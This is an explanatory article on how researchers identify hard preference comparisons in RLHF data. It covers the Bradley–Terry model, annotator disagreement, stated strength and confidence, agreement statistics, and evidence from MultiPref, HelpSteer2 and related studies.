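# Human signals that a preference comparison is hard, and how well they agree

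## What is a hard comparison, and which human signals might show it?

Companies that build large language models train them partly on human judgments of which of two responses is better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark the response they prefer in each pair, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Developers then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

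Some preference comparisons are much harder than others. If only one response answers the question, nearly everyone picks it within seconds. If both are competent, or if one contains a mistake that only a specialist would notice, people hesitate, contradict one another or guess. Researchers want to identify hard comparisons so they can give them to more people, give them less weight in training, or drop them. They can use five signals: how much people disagree about a pair, how strongly they say they prefer one response, how confident they say they are, how long they take, and how similar the two responses are.

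### What a reward model learns from a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it. A rater (many papers write "annotator") reads all three and picks the better response, though some tasks also allow a tie. Most preference datasets, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, are lists of triples containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, so they don't record how close the choice was.

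The reward model gives each response a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The preference probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and it is close to 0.5 when the gap is small. The last column of the table assumes four raters who judge independently, each with the probability in the middle column.

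| Gap, r_A − r_B | Chance that a rater prefers A | Chance that four raters all choose the same response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 82.3% |

The formula follows from a simple model of a rater described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). Each response has a utility, meaning how good it is for that rater. On any one occasion, the rater's impression of a response is its utility plus a random error, and the rater picks the response that makes the better impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the probability of choosing A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. In this model, raters with the same utilities disagree only because their errors differ, and they disagree more often when the two responses are closer in utility.

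Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one pair is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows, so one recorded choice pulls the scores apart whether the rater was certain or guessing. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that people usually judge each pair only once in large RLHF datasets, and that in principle such labels could drive the gaps towards infinity. In practice the gaps stay finite because the reward model is a neural network, which tends to give similar scores to similar responses. The gaps therefore carry some information about how strong the preference was, but indirectly. Researchers look at the reward margin, the difference between a pair's two scores, rather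 than the scores themselves because adding the same amount to both doesn't change the loss.

### Three reasons why a pair is hard

The Bradley–Terry model represents difficulty only as a small gap in utility between the two options. Actual pairs can be hard for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

A comparison may be hard because the two responses are about equally good. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-line notice that the office will be shut on Friday. One response is "The office will be closed this Friday," and the other is "Please note that the office is closed on Friday." Most raters would find them equally good. This is a close pair, the kind of difficulty that the Bradley–Terry model describes. More raters would eventually show which response is slightly better, but the difference matters little.

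Raters may want different things. Suppose someone asks whether to repot a basil plant. One response reads "Yes, if roots are coming out of the bottom," and the other is a six-paragraph guide to soil, pots and watering. A rater in a hurry firmly prefers the short one, and a keen gardener just as firmly prefers the guide. In a contested pair like this, neither rater has made a mistake, and adding raters would only show how many people prefer each response. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) recounts that work on language data has for years treated such disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or differing values, not just as measurement error.

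The third reason a comparison can be hard is that checking the responses takes work. Suppose the prompt asks whether 2,027 is a prime number, and one response says that it is while the other says that it is the product of two primes. The number is prime, and everyone who knew that would choose the same response. To find the answer by hand, a rater has to try dividing by the fourteen primes up to 43. A rater who skips this work guesses or goes by tone, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters sometimes reward a confident manner even when the answer is wrong. A pair like this needs a rater with more time or knowledge, because ten more hurried guesses would help very little.

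A single vote from each rater does not distinguish a close pair from a contested one. Suppose every rater has a 50% chance of choosing the short response on the close pair, while on the contested pair half of all raters choose it 95% of the time and the other half choose it 5% of the time. The average chance of a vote for the short response is 50% on both pairs, and four raters drawn at random will be unanimous one time in eight on either. A second vote from the same people would help tell the pairs apart, since raters on the contested pair would usually repeat their choice and raters on the close pair might well switch, but datasets rarely contain second votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot reveal what types of rater lie behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Forced choice also makes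 votes harder to interpret, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) discusses. When a task doesn't allow ties, raters who see no difference still have to pick a response, and their picks look like opinions.

### The five signals

**Disagreement** is how much raters' judgments of the same pair differ. It should appear on close pairs, where votes are close to random, and on contested pairs, where raters hold firm, opposing views. It reveals a hard-to-check pair only if the raters guess differently. If they are all misled by the same confident error, the pair looks easy. Measuring disagreement also requires paying several raters per pair.

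**Stated strength** is the rater's own report of how much better the preferred response is, usually "slightly" or "clearly". An answer of "slightly" suggests a close pair. When raters disagree, stated strength can also help identify contested pairs, since some raters should clearly prefer one response and others should clearly prefer the other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which response was better, but left out pairs on which every judgment was a tie or a slight preference.

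**Stated confidence** is the rater's report of how sure they are that their judgment is right. It should mainly identify pairs that are hard to check. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) told raters to choose "Not confident/Unsure" when they could not verify key information in a response. Confidence should stay high on a contested pair, because the gardener is sure of wanting the guide. It does not reveal errors that the rater has not noticed.

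**Annotation time** is the time logged for judging one pair. Checking takes minutes, so a long time may indicate a hard-to-check pair, if the rater did the checking. It may also indicate a close pair, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. The drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choice, predicts this pattern. Annotation time is of little use for identifying contested pairs, where each camp may decide quickly. It also includes reading time, so it tends to be longer for slow readers and long responses.

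**Response similarity** is how alike the two responses are in wording, meaning or quality. Researchers can compute similarity of wording before anyone rates the pair, but similarity of quality has to come from someone's scores. Similar responses should be close in utility, so similarity is a signal of close pairs, though an imperfect one. For example, "2,027 is prime" and "2,027 is not prime" differ by one word, but only the first is true.

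### No answer key

Nobody can check these signals directly against how hard a pair really was, because difficulty depends on raters' unobserved utilities and on what raters would conclude if they checked everything. Kaufmann and colleagues could compare a signal with the truth only in simulation. They invented items with known utilities, generated choices and response times by formula, and measured how closely the order of pairs by response time matched their order by utility gap. They note that real datasets generally lack true utilities, so on real data they tested the signal indirectly, by checking whether a reward model made better predictions when its training used the signal.

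Another approach, used in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), is to estimate the true preferences from the votes by alternating between two steps. The first step uses the current estimate of the true preference on every pair to work out how often each rater gives each label, which yields a reliability score per rater. The second uses those scores to re-estimate the true preferences, with more weight on the reliable raters. The method does not penalize raters for having received more ambiguous pairs. But it estimates the true preferences from the same votes it uses to score the raters, and it assumes that each pair has one true preference. The basil pair has none, so the method would score whichever camp is smaller as unreliable.

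Asking raters for a preference assumes that they have one. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), this assumption holds to varying degrees for different tasks and people, and researchers don't yet have tools to tell how well it holds for a given judgment.

The remaining option is to compare the signals with one another and with model estimates. If two signals single out the same pairs, they may both be tracking difficulty, or something else such as length, since long responses take longer to read and give raters more to disagree about. If the signals do not match, at least one of them is measuring something other than difficulty or is too noisy to measure anything well, since noise limits how strongly a signal can correlate with anything.

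### Rank correlation, κ and α

Studies of these signals rely on a few statistics. One compares two signals, and the others measure how well raters agree.

**Rank correlation (ρ)** measures how closely two signals agree on the order of the same pairs. Suppose raters spend 30, 45, 60, 90 and 400 seconds on five pairs, which therefore rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by time, and the same pairs rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by disagreement. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, squares the difference between each pair's two ranks and adds up the squares, here 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. With n pairs and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Only the order counts, so ρ would still be 0.8 if the slowest judgment had taken 100 seconds instead of 400. That suits annotation times, in which one long break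 can outweigh a hundred ordinary judgments. Tied pairs share an average rank, which lowers the maximum ρ. For example, a signal with two equally common levels, such as "slightly" and "clearly", cannot get above about 0.87 against a signal without ties.

**Cohen's κ** measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If p is the share of pairs on which they agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, κ = (p − e) / (1 − e). Suppose two raters judge ten pairs and agree on eight. If each chose A five times, they would agree on half the pairs by chance, and κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each chose A nine times, chance agreement would be 0.82, and κ would be about −0.11. Raw agreement is high whenever both raters mostly choose the same answer, and κ corrects for that. For scores on a scale, quadratic weighted κ weights each disagreement by the square of the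 distance between the scores, so 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 0 against 1.

**Krippendorff's α** also measures agreement relative to chance, but it works for any number of raters and allows missing votes. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose three raters vote A, A, A on one pair, B, B on a second and A, B on a third, with one rater missing the last two pairs. If we pick one of the seven votes at random and then another vote on the same pair, the two differ with probability 2/7, because only the third pair has a disagreement. Two votes picked at random from all seven differ with probability 4/7, so α = 1 − (2/7)/(4/7) = 0.5. As with κ, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. α can also give credit for partial agreement. Zhang and colleagues had three people label the causes of disagreement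 in a sample of pairs, and counted overlapping sets of causes as partial agreement when computing α. For MultiPref, α was 0.68, while κ, which required the sets to match exactly, was 0.59.

### Two datasets with several raters per pair

Checking signals against one another requires data in which several people judged the same pair and each person's answer was recorded. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes such datasets as scarce. PRISM, a well-known preference dataset, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. Most of the evidence on hard pairs comes from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

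MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs built from 5,323 prompts, with responses from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the experts as holding a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each rater marked one response as clearly or slightly better, or called a tie, which makes a five-point scale. They also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons for their preferences. The dataset logs the time spent on each judgment, including these extra questions. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters, but Kaufmann and colleagues count 227.

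HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, collected scores instead of direct comparisons. About 1,000 people in the United States, recruited by Scale AI, rated each response on a five-step scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. (Wang and colleagues number the steps 0 to 4, Zhang and colleagues 1 to 5.) Each rater scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other to keep the scores consistent. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where users post their conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers removed prompts that involved code or languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues infer a preference by subtracting one helpfulness score from the other. They treat a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

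Three people initially rated each HelpSteer2 response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed best, removed raters who often disagreed with the others, and finally deleted every pair on which the raters still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. Altogether, they removed about half of the annotations. The weighted κ for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after improvements to the process, and 0.791 after the final deletion. This filtering may help in training a reward model, but it makes the data much less useful for studying hard pairs, because it removes contested pairs along with careless ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements can come from personal preference. Zhang and colleagues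 have since released the individual ratings for about 12,000 pairs, including deleted pairs, and their version is better suited to questions about difficulty.

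## What does disagreement between annotators say about a pair?

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five judgments per pair, which is a lot for preference data but still a small sample. A few votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all suitable raters who prefer response A, so disagreement among those voters is also only a rough signal of difficulty.

### Four votes are a small sample

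Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. Four raters all choose A with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240 and all choose B with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.008, so they are unanimous 24.8% of the time. They would be unanimous 12.5% of the time if opinion were evenly split and 65.6% of the time if 90% preferred A. The table gives the chance of each vote split, regardless of which response wins.

| Share of people who prefer A | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
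|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 24.8% | 48.7% | 26.5% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |

A 3–1 vote is almost equally likely whether opinion is evenly split or 70% of people prefer A, so it barely helps distinguish the two cases. A 2–2 vote is more informative, since it is nearly eight times as likely when opinion is evenly split as when 90% prefer A. Four votes can also favor the less popular response. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of the four raters favors A 65% of the time and B 8% of the time, and the rest are 2–2 splits.

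If a third of a dataset's pairs came from each row, 36% of the pairs with unanimous votes would come from the 50% and 70% groups. Four new raters would be unanimous on only about half of those unanimous pairs. Adding raters improves the estimates slowly. When the true share is 70%, the standard error of the estimated share is 23 percentage points with four raters and still 10 points with twenty. Disagreement is therefore much more informative about large groups of pairs than about any single pair.

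### A weighted agreement score

Votes carry more information when raters also report the strength of their preference. For MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues combine direction and strength in one score:

Agreement = (1.0 × (n_c⁺ − n_c⁻) + 0.5 × (n_s⁺ − n_s⁻)) / N

Here n_c⁺ and n_s⁺ are the numbers of clear and slight votes for the chosen response, n_c⁻ and n_s⁻ are the corresponding numbers for the rejected response, and N is the total number of votes, including ties. If three raters clearly prefer the chosen response and one slightly prefers the other, the score is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. The table gives scores for several other cases. Its last column is the standard deviation of the four votes, counting a clear vote as 1 or −1, a slight vote as 0.5 or −0.5 and a tie as 0.

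| Four votes | Agreement score | Spread of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Four clear for A | 1 | 0 |
| Three clear for A, one slight for B | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Three clear for A, one clear for B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Four slight for A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four ties | 0 | 0 |
| Two slight for A, two slight for B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two clear for A, two clear for B | 0 | 1 |

Averaging four annotators' votes can give a close pair and a contested pair the same score. A close pair might get four ties and a contested pair two clear votes for each response, and both would score 0. Similarly, a score of 0.5 can mean that all four annotators slightly prefer A, or that three strongly prefer A and one strongly prefers B. Reporting the spread of the votes as well would separate these cases, as far as four votes can.

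The score is also coarse. With four raters it moves in steps of 0.125, so its size has only nine possible values and many pairs share the same one. About 26% of the MultiPref judgments that Kaufmann and colleagues used are ties, which pull scores towards 0.

Even so, the score helped in training. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to put the rewards of two responses further apart when annotators agreed more. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, these models averaged 55.6%, compared with 52.6% for models that learned only from the choices. However, the score needs four judgments per pair, while the baseline learned from one. Confusing close pairs with contested ones may do little harm here, because a small gap between the two rewards is about the best that a standard reward model can do on either kind. The confusion matters more to someone deciding whether to drop a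 pair, collect more votes on it, or record that two groups of people want different things.

### How often raters diverge, and over what

Zhang and colleagues classify a pair as diverging only if annotators cast opposing votes that are not all slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Quadratic weighted κ is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so agreement is well above chance but far from perfect. Reward models trained on these datasets tend to favor one response almost as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agree.

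The definition is broad enough to count a pair with three clear votes for A and one slight vote for B as diverging, although its agreement score is a fairly high 0.625. Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter category, in which at least one rater significantly preferred A and at least one significantly preferred B. It covers 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These are the best candidates for contested pairs in either dataset.

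HelpSteer2 has less divergence than MultiPref partly because it has fewer raters per pair. If 90% of people preferred the same response on every pair, four raters would disagree on 34% of pairs and three raters on 27%. The raters also answered different questions, since only those for MultiPref compared the responses directly.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Three of them then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below each add up to about 160%.

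| Cause | Example from the datasets | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two ways of laying out a comparison of hot pot styles | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | A doubtful algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
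| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to advise on physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
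| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic question | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that raters as a group tend to favor longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The underspecified prompt in the table shows a different problem. One response described PostgreSQL, a database program, in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a rater's vote depends on which one they had in mind.

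The two kinds of disagreement over safety and refusals are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 consists mostly of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The frequency of each kind of disagreement therefore depends on the prompts as well as the raters. The frequencies also come from small samples, so each could easily be off by several percentage points.

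### Taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences between individuals rather than from annotation errors. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. Their table supports a weaker version of this claim, since they did not list an error in a response as a cause in 86% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 76% of those from HelpSteer2. Checking facts more carefully would probably not settle most of these disagreements.

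It is harder to establish whether taste decided the votes. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as made-up facts, but no category covers mistakes by raters, such as misreading the prompt, skimming the longer response or clicking the wrong button. In the necklace pair, one response is nearly seven times as long as the other. If a rater skipped the second half of the longer response, someone reading the pair afterwards could not tell, and would label the cause of the disagreement as verbosity.

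The study also lacks a comparison group, because the researchers looked for causes only in diverging pairs. Responses to the same prompt often differ in length and layout even when raters agree. If verbosity also differed as noticeably in 38% of the agreed pairs, it would not explain why raters disagreed on the diverging ones. Labeling a sample of agreed pairs in the same way would show how much each cause contributes.

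The rates of divergence do not show whether raters have different tastes either, because mistakes can produce similar rates. Suppose that all raters have identical tastes, that each picks the wrong response one time in ten, and that half of the right votes and half of the wrong votes are clear. With four raters per pair, 32% of pairs would count as diverging, and 16% would have clear votes on both sides. The MultiPref figures are 39% and 11%. Real raters do not behave this simply, and many of their votes are ties, but a dataset with no differences in taste could still have rates similar to MultiPref's.

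MultiPref had two experts and two crowdworkers judge each pair, which gives one way to look for mistakes. If the four split 2–2 at random, the two experts would agree with each other one time in three. If they agreed much more often than that, it would suggest that the experts noticed things the crowdworkers missed, or cared about different things. Having the same people judge each pair again would be a better test for mistakes.

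### Do the same pairs stay disputed when the question changes?

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) came close to running this test in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half from its helpfulness portion and half from its harmlessness portion. Each item was a conversation with two possible responses. The raters were 33 students in a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each item. The researchers kept the instructions vague so that raters could apply their own ideas of quality.

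Each student judged the same items in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was slightly or much better.

Overall agreement was similar for single ratings (weighted κ = 0.48) and comparisons (weighted κ = 0.43). When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the single ratings into preferences and compared only which response was preferred, κ was 0.38 for single ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. The study did not find that comparisons were easier or more consistent than ratings, although developers often collect them because they expect both advantages.

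Yet the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how far apart the two students' answers were on each item, and the correlation between the formats was only 0.2. They also listed the items on which the answers were at least 3 points apart, which were about 10% of the single ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two lists was 0.25, on a scale where identical lists score 1 and random lists of these sizes score roughly 0.11. They concluded that the difficulty of judging depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

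The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears, because two raters are too few to identify disputed items reliably. Suppose that raters choose at random on half of the items and all agree on the other half, and that two new raters judge every item in each of two rounds. Even if the question stays the same, the correlation between disagreement in the first round and disagreement in the second is only 0.33. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore not far below what one might see without any change of format. The study would have needed a second round in the same format to separate the effect of the question from chance.

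The students agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with one another. A student's preference in the comparison matched the one implied by their own single ratings 60% of the time. Two different students gave matching preferences 54% of the time with single ratings and 59% with comparisons. After correcting for chance, the gap is somewhat larger, with κ at 0.50 for the same student across formats and about 0.4 for different students within one format. If disagreement came mainly from lasting differences in taste, students should agree with themselves much more than with one another. The change of format may have changed what they paid attention to, or their judgments may have been unsteady. Under either explanation, stable taste can account for less of the disagreement than Zhang and colleagues suggest, at least for these students and this kind of prompt.

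Pooling the judgments did not reveal a clear preference on the disputed items. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the single ratings into preferences and added them to the comparisons, giving four judgments per item. On the items that had been disputed in the comparisons, Krippendorff's α rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which is still slightly worse than chance. On the undisputed items, it fell from 0.72 to 0.55. Some movement of this kind is inevitable, since the researchers had sorted the items by the same votes that made α so low or so high.

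### What else moves agreement

Agreement can also change for reasons that have little to do with how hard the items are, such as how raters enter their judgments. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) studied six trained annotators at Google who had spent at least six months judging summaries of articles. With their usual interface, the annotators picked the best of five summaries. The new interface had a more readable layout and a tool that highlighted every occurrence of a word in the article and the summaries, and it asked annotators to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. With each interface, they judged summaries of 500 articles, with three annotations per article.

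The researchers designed the new interface with the annotators, but average agreement (κ) between pairs of annotators fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the drop. Gooding and colleagues also attribute the drop to the ranking task, which takes more thought than picking one summary.

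The highlighting tool itself seems a less likely cause. Among the five annotators whose average agreement with the others fell, the one who used the tool most had the smallest drop, though the sixth annotator, whose agreement did not fall, never used it. With only six people and several changes made at once, the study cannot separate their effects. It does show that the same team can produce noticeably different values of κ on similar work. κ also depends on who the raters are. With the old interface alone, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.74 across individual pairs of annotators.

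The new interface also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting. Gooding and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between these changes and agreement, and suggest that the changes reveal uncertainty. If this holds up in larger studies, an interface could flag difficult comparisons without additional raters or questions.

Discussion between raters can raise agreement considerably. Gooding and colleagues report that in an earlier project on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed with one another. The discussion led the researchers to a common view but did not make the summaries easier to compare.

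Timing may matter too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) collected 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Three native-speaking students labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. The software logged when each student submitted each label, so the researchers could group the tweets by the time between the first and last labels. They measured agreement with Randolph's κ, which works for several raters and assumes every label is equally likely by chance.

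| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The tweets themselves do not seem to explain this pattern. Agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, with κ between 0.73 and 0.77. Students took about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

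The three students labeled the early batches at around the same time, usually within a day of one another, and later ones much further apart, averaging over 20 days in the last batch. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, but the growing time gap may not be the cause. Over the same period, two of the students increasingly gave the same label to several tweets in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of fatigue, and university deadlines were approaching. Tweets labeled close together in time therefore tended to be the ones students judged when they were fresh and less busy. Comparing tweets within the same batch would help separate the effect of timing from those of fatigue and workload.

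The students may also have discussed their answers. They could not see one another's labels, but three people who reach the same tweet within a minute may well be in the same room. The log would look the same whether they answered separately or together, and a κ of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear.

Judging the sentiment of a tweet is simpler than comparing two long responses, so these effects may differ in size for preference data. But fatigue, shifting standards and conversation can affect either task. Researchers who use disagreement to find hard pairs should first check whether it varies by batch, date or group of raters. Otherwise, they may label a pair as hard when its raters were just tired.

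## Do raters' own reports of strength and confidence mark the hard pairs?

Measuring disagreement takes several raters per pair, but most preference data has only one. Asking that rater how much better the preferred response is, or how sure they are of the choice, takes one extra click. Some of this data already exists because developers use stated strength in training. These reports can help find hard pairs only if they predict something else, such as whether the rater would make the same choice again or whether other raters make it too.

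### A large difference or a sure choice

Strength is how much better one response is than the other, and confidence is how sure the rater is of having picked the better one. Suppose someone asks how long to hard-boil an egg. Both responses say ten minutes, and response A adds that cold water afterwards makes the shell easier to peel. A rater can be certain that A is better, but only slightly. Now suppose someone asks whether 14-gauge copper wire is thick enough for a 20-amp household circuit in the United States. Response A says no and response B says yes. Following the wrong answer could start a fire, so the better response is much better, but a rater who knows nothing about wiring can only guess which one it is.

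These two raters might still report the same strength. Suppose the egg rater knows that A leads by 0.6 in utility. The wiring rater thinks there is a 60% chance that A leads by 3 and a 40% chance that it trails by 3, so A's average lead is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. If both report the average lead, both will answer "slightly better", even though the egg pair is close and the wiring pair is hard to check. Asking about confidence would separate them, because the egg rater would say "certain" and the wiring rater "a guess".

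If the form asks only about strength, the wiring rater could also answer "much better", reasoning that A is far better if it is right. Some raters will give a weaker answer because of their doubt and others won't, so the same answer can reflect different judgments.

### The scales in use, and where ties fit

Most of the evidence on preference pairs comes from four collections of judgments. Two are MultiPref and HelpSteer2, described earlier. The third comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of chatbots that remember their users. The fourth, from *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), consists of comparisons of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

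| Data | What the rater reports | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Strength: clearly or slightly better | Allowed |
| HelpSteer2 | Strength, inferred from two separate scores: a gap of 1 is slight, 2 or more is significant | Equal scores |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) | Strength: much or slightly better | "About the same" |
| Chang and colleagues | Confidence: a guess, leaning or certain | Not allowed |

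On a strength scale, a tie is the midpoint between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better". It can mean that the rater examined both responses and found them equal, or that the rater could not tell which was better. A forced choice with a confidence rating has a similar problem. A rater who finds the responses equal still has to pick one and will probably call it a guess, as will a rater who could not tell which was better. To separate these cases, a form would need both a tie option and a question about confidence, so that a rater could report being certain of a tie.

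The tie rate depends partly on which responses people compare. In the memory study, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. Among pairs that models wrote under the study's ordinary instructions, the rate was 10% when Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote both responses and 21% when GPT-5.2 did.

### Do people repeat their strong preferences?

The memory study directly tested stated strength. The researchers found participants through Prolific, a recruitment website, and kept the judgments of 87 of them. Participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both responses, but it had access to notes about the participant's life and tastes for only one. Because the judgments depended on participants' own questions and lives, nobody else could really judge on their behalf. The researchers therefore compared each person's judgments with that person's other judgments.

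Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response on 51 pairs (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6%).

The Bradley–Terry model can convert these repeat rates into gaps between the scores of the two responses. If a rater picks response A with probability p on each occasion, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 73.9% corresponds to p = 0.85 and a score gap of about 1.7, while a rate of 58.6% corresponds to p = 0.71 and a gap of about 0.9. This calculation treats all pairs in a group as equally hard and ignores ties, but it suggests that the score gap is about twice as large for pairs rated "much better" as for the other group.

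However, the gap of 15 percentage points is very uncertain because there were so few judgments. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 points. Even if both kinds of choice were equally stable, samples of this size would show a gap at least this large in either direction about one time in six. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 75 judgments came from only ten people and some people are steadier than others. A study would need about 150 choices of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points.

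The repeated pairs were also unusual. Before anyone judged them, a language model had screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which the participant's notes changed the response most. Close pairs were therefore probably rarer than in ordinary data, yet people still failed to repeat about a third of their choices. Some of those failures may have been small changes of mind, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure. Of the repeated choices, 61% had been "much better" the first time, compared with 43% of all the preferences the study kept, perhaps because the ten people who came back used the top of the scale more freely.

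The researchers nevertheless considered the "slightly better" choices too inconsistent to use. They trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 "much better" choices and discarded 382 others. If the estimates above are roughly right, 71% of "slightly better" choices still favor the response that the rater usually prefers. Giving such choices less weight might have been better than dropping them.

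Experts who compared paintings were more consistent. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge pairs of pictures, with ties allowed, and showed each specialist 30 of the pairs twice. The specialists repeated their first answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the person. However, a pair could reappear after only ten others, so some specialists may have remembered their answers. The three-day wait in the memory study made remembering less likely.

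### Do other raters share a strong preference?

A rater can have a strong, stable preference that no other rater shares. Zhang and colleagues count 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as diverging, and on each of these pairs at least one rater had a clear preference that another rater contradicted.

Disagreement in MultiPref was mostly mild. Raters clearly preferred opposite responses on 11% of pairs, and on another 28% they preferred opposite responses but one side had only slight preferences. The corresponding figures for HelpSteer2 are 15% and 9%, but the researchers inferred strength of preference from separate scores, and raters might not have described their preferences the same way.

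These percentages count pairs rather than votes, so three clear votes for A against one slight vote for B count as one diverging pair, even though three clear votes were contradicted. They also don't show whether other raters contradict clear votes less often than slight ones. Finding out would require counting, for each vote, how often the other raters of the same pair chose the other response.

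A single rater's clear preference could come from an easy pair that everyone would judge the same way, or from a contested pair on which half of all raters would clearly prefer the other response.

### Are confident raters more likely to agree?

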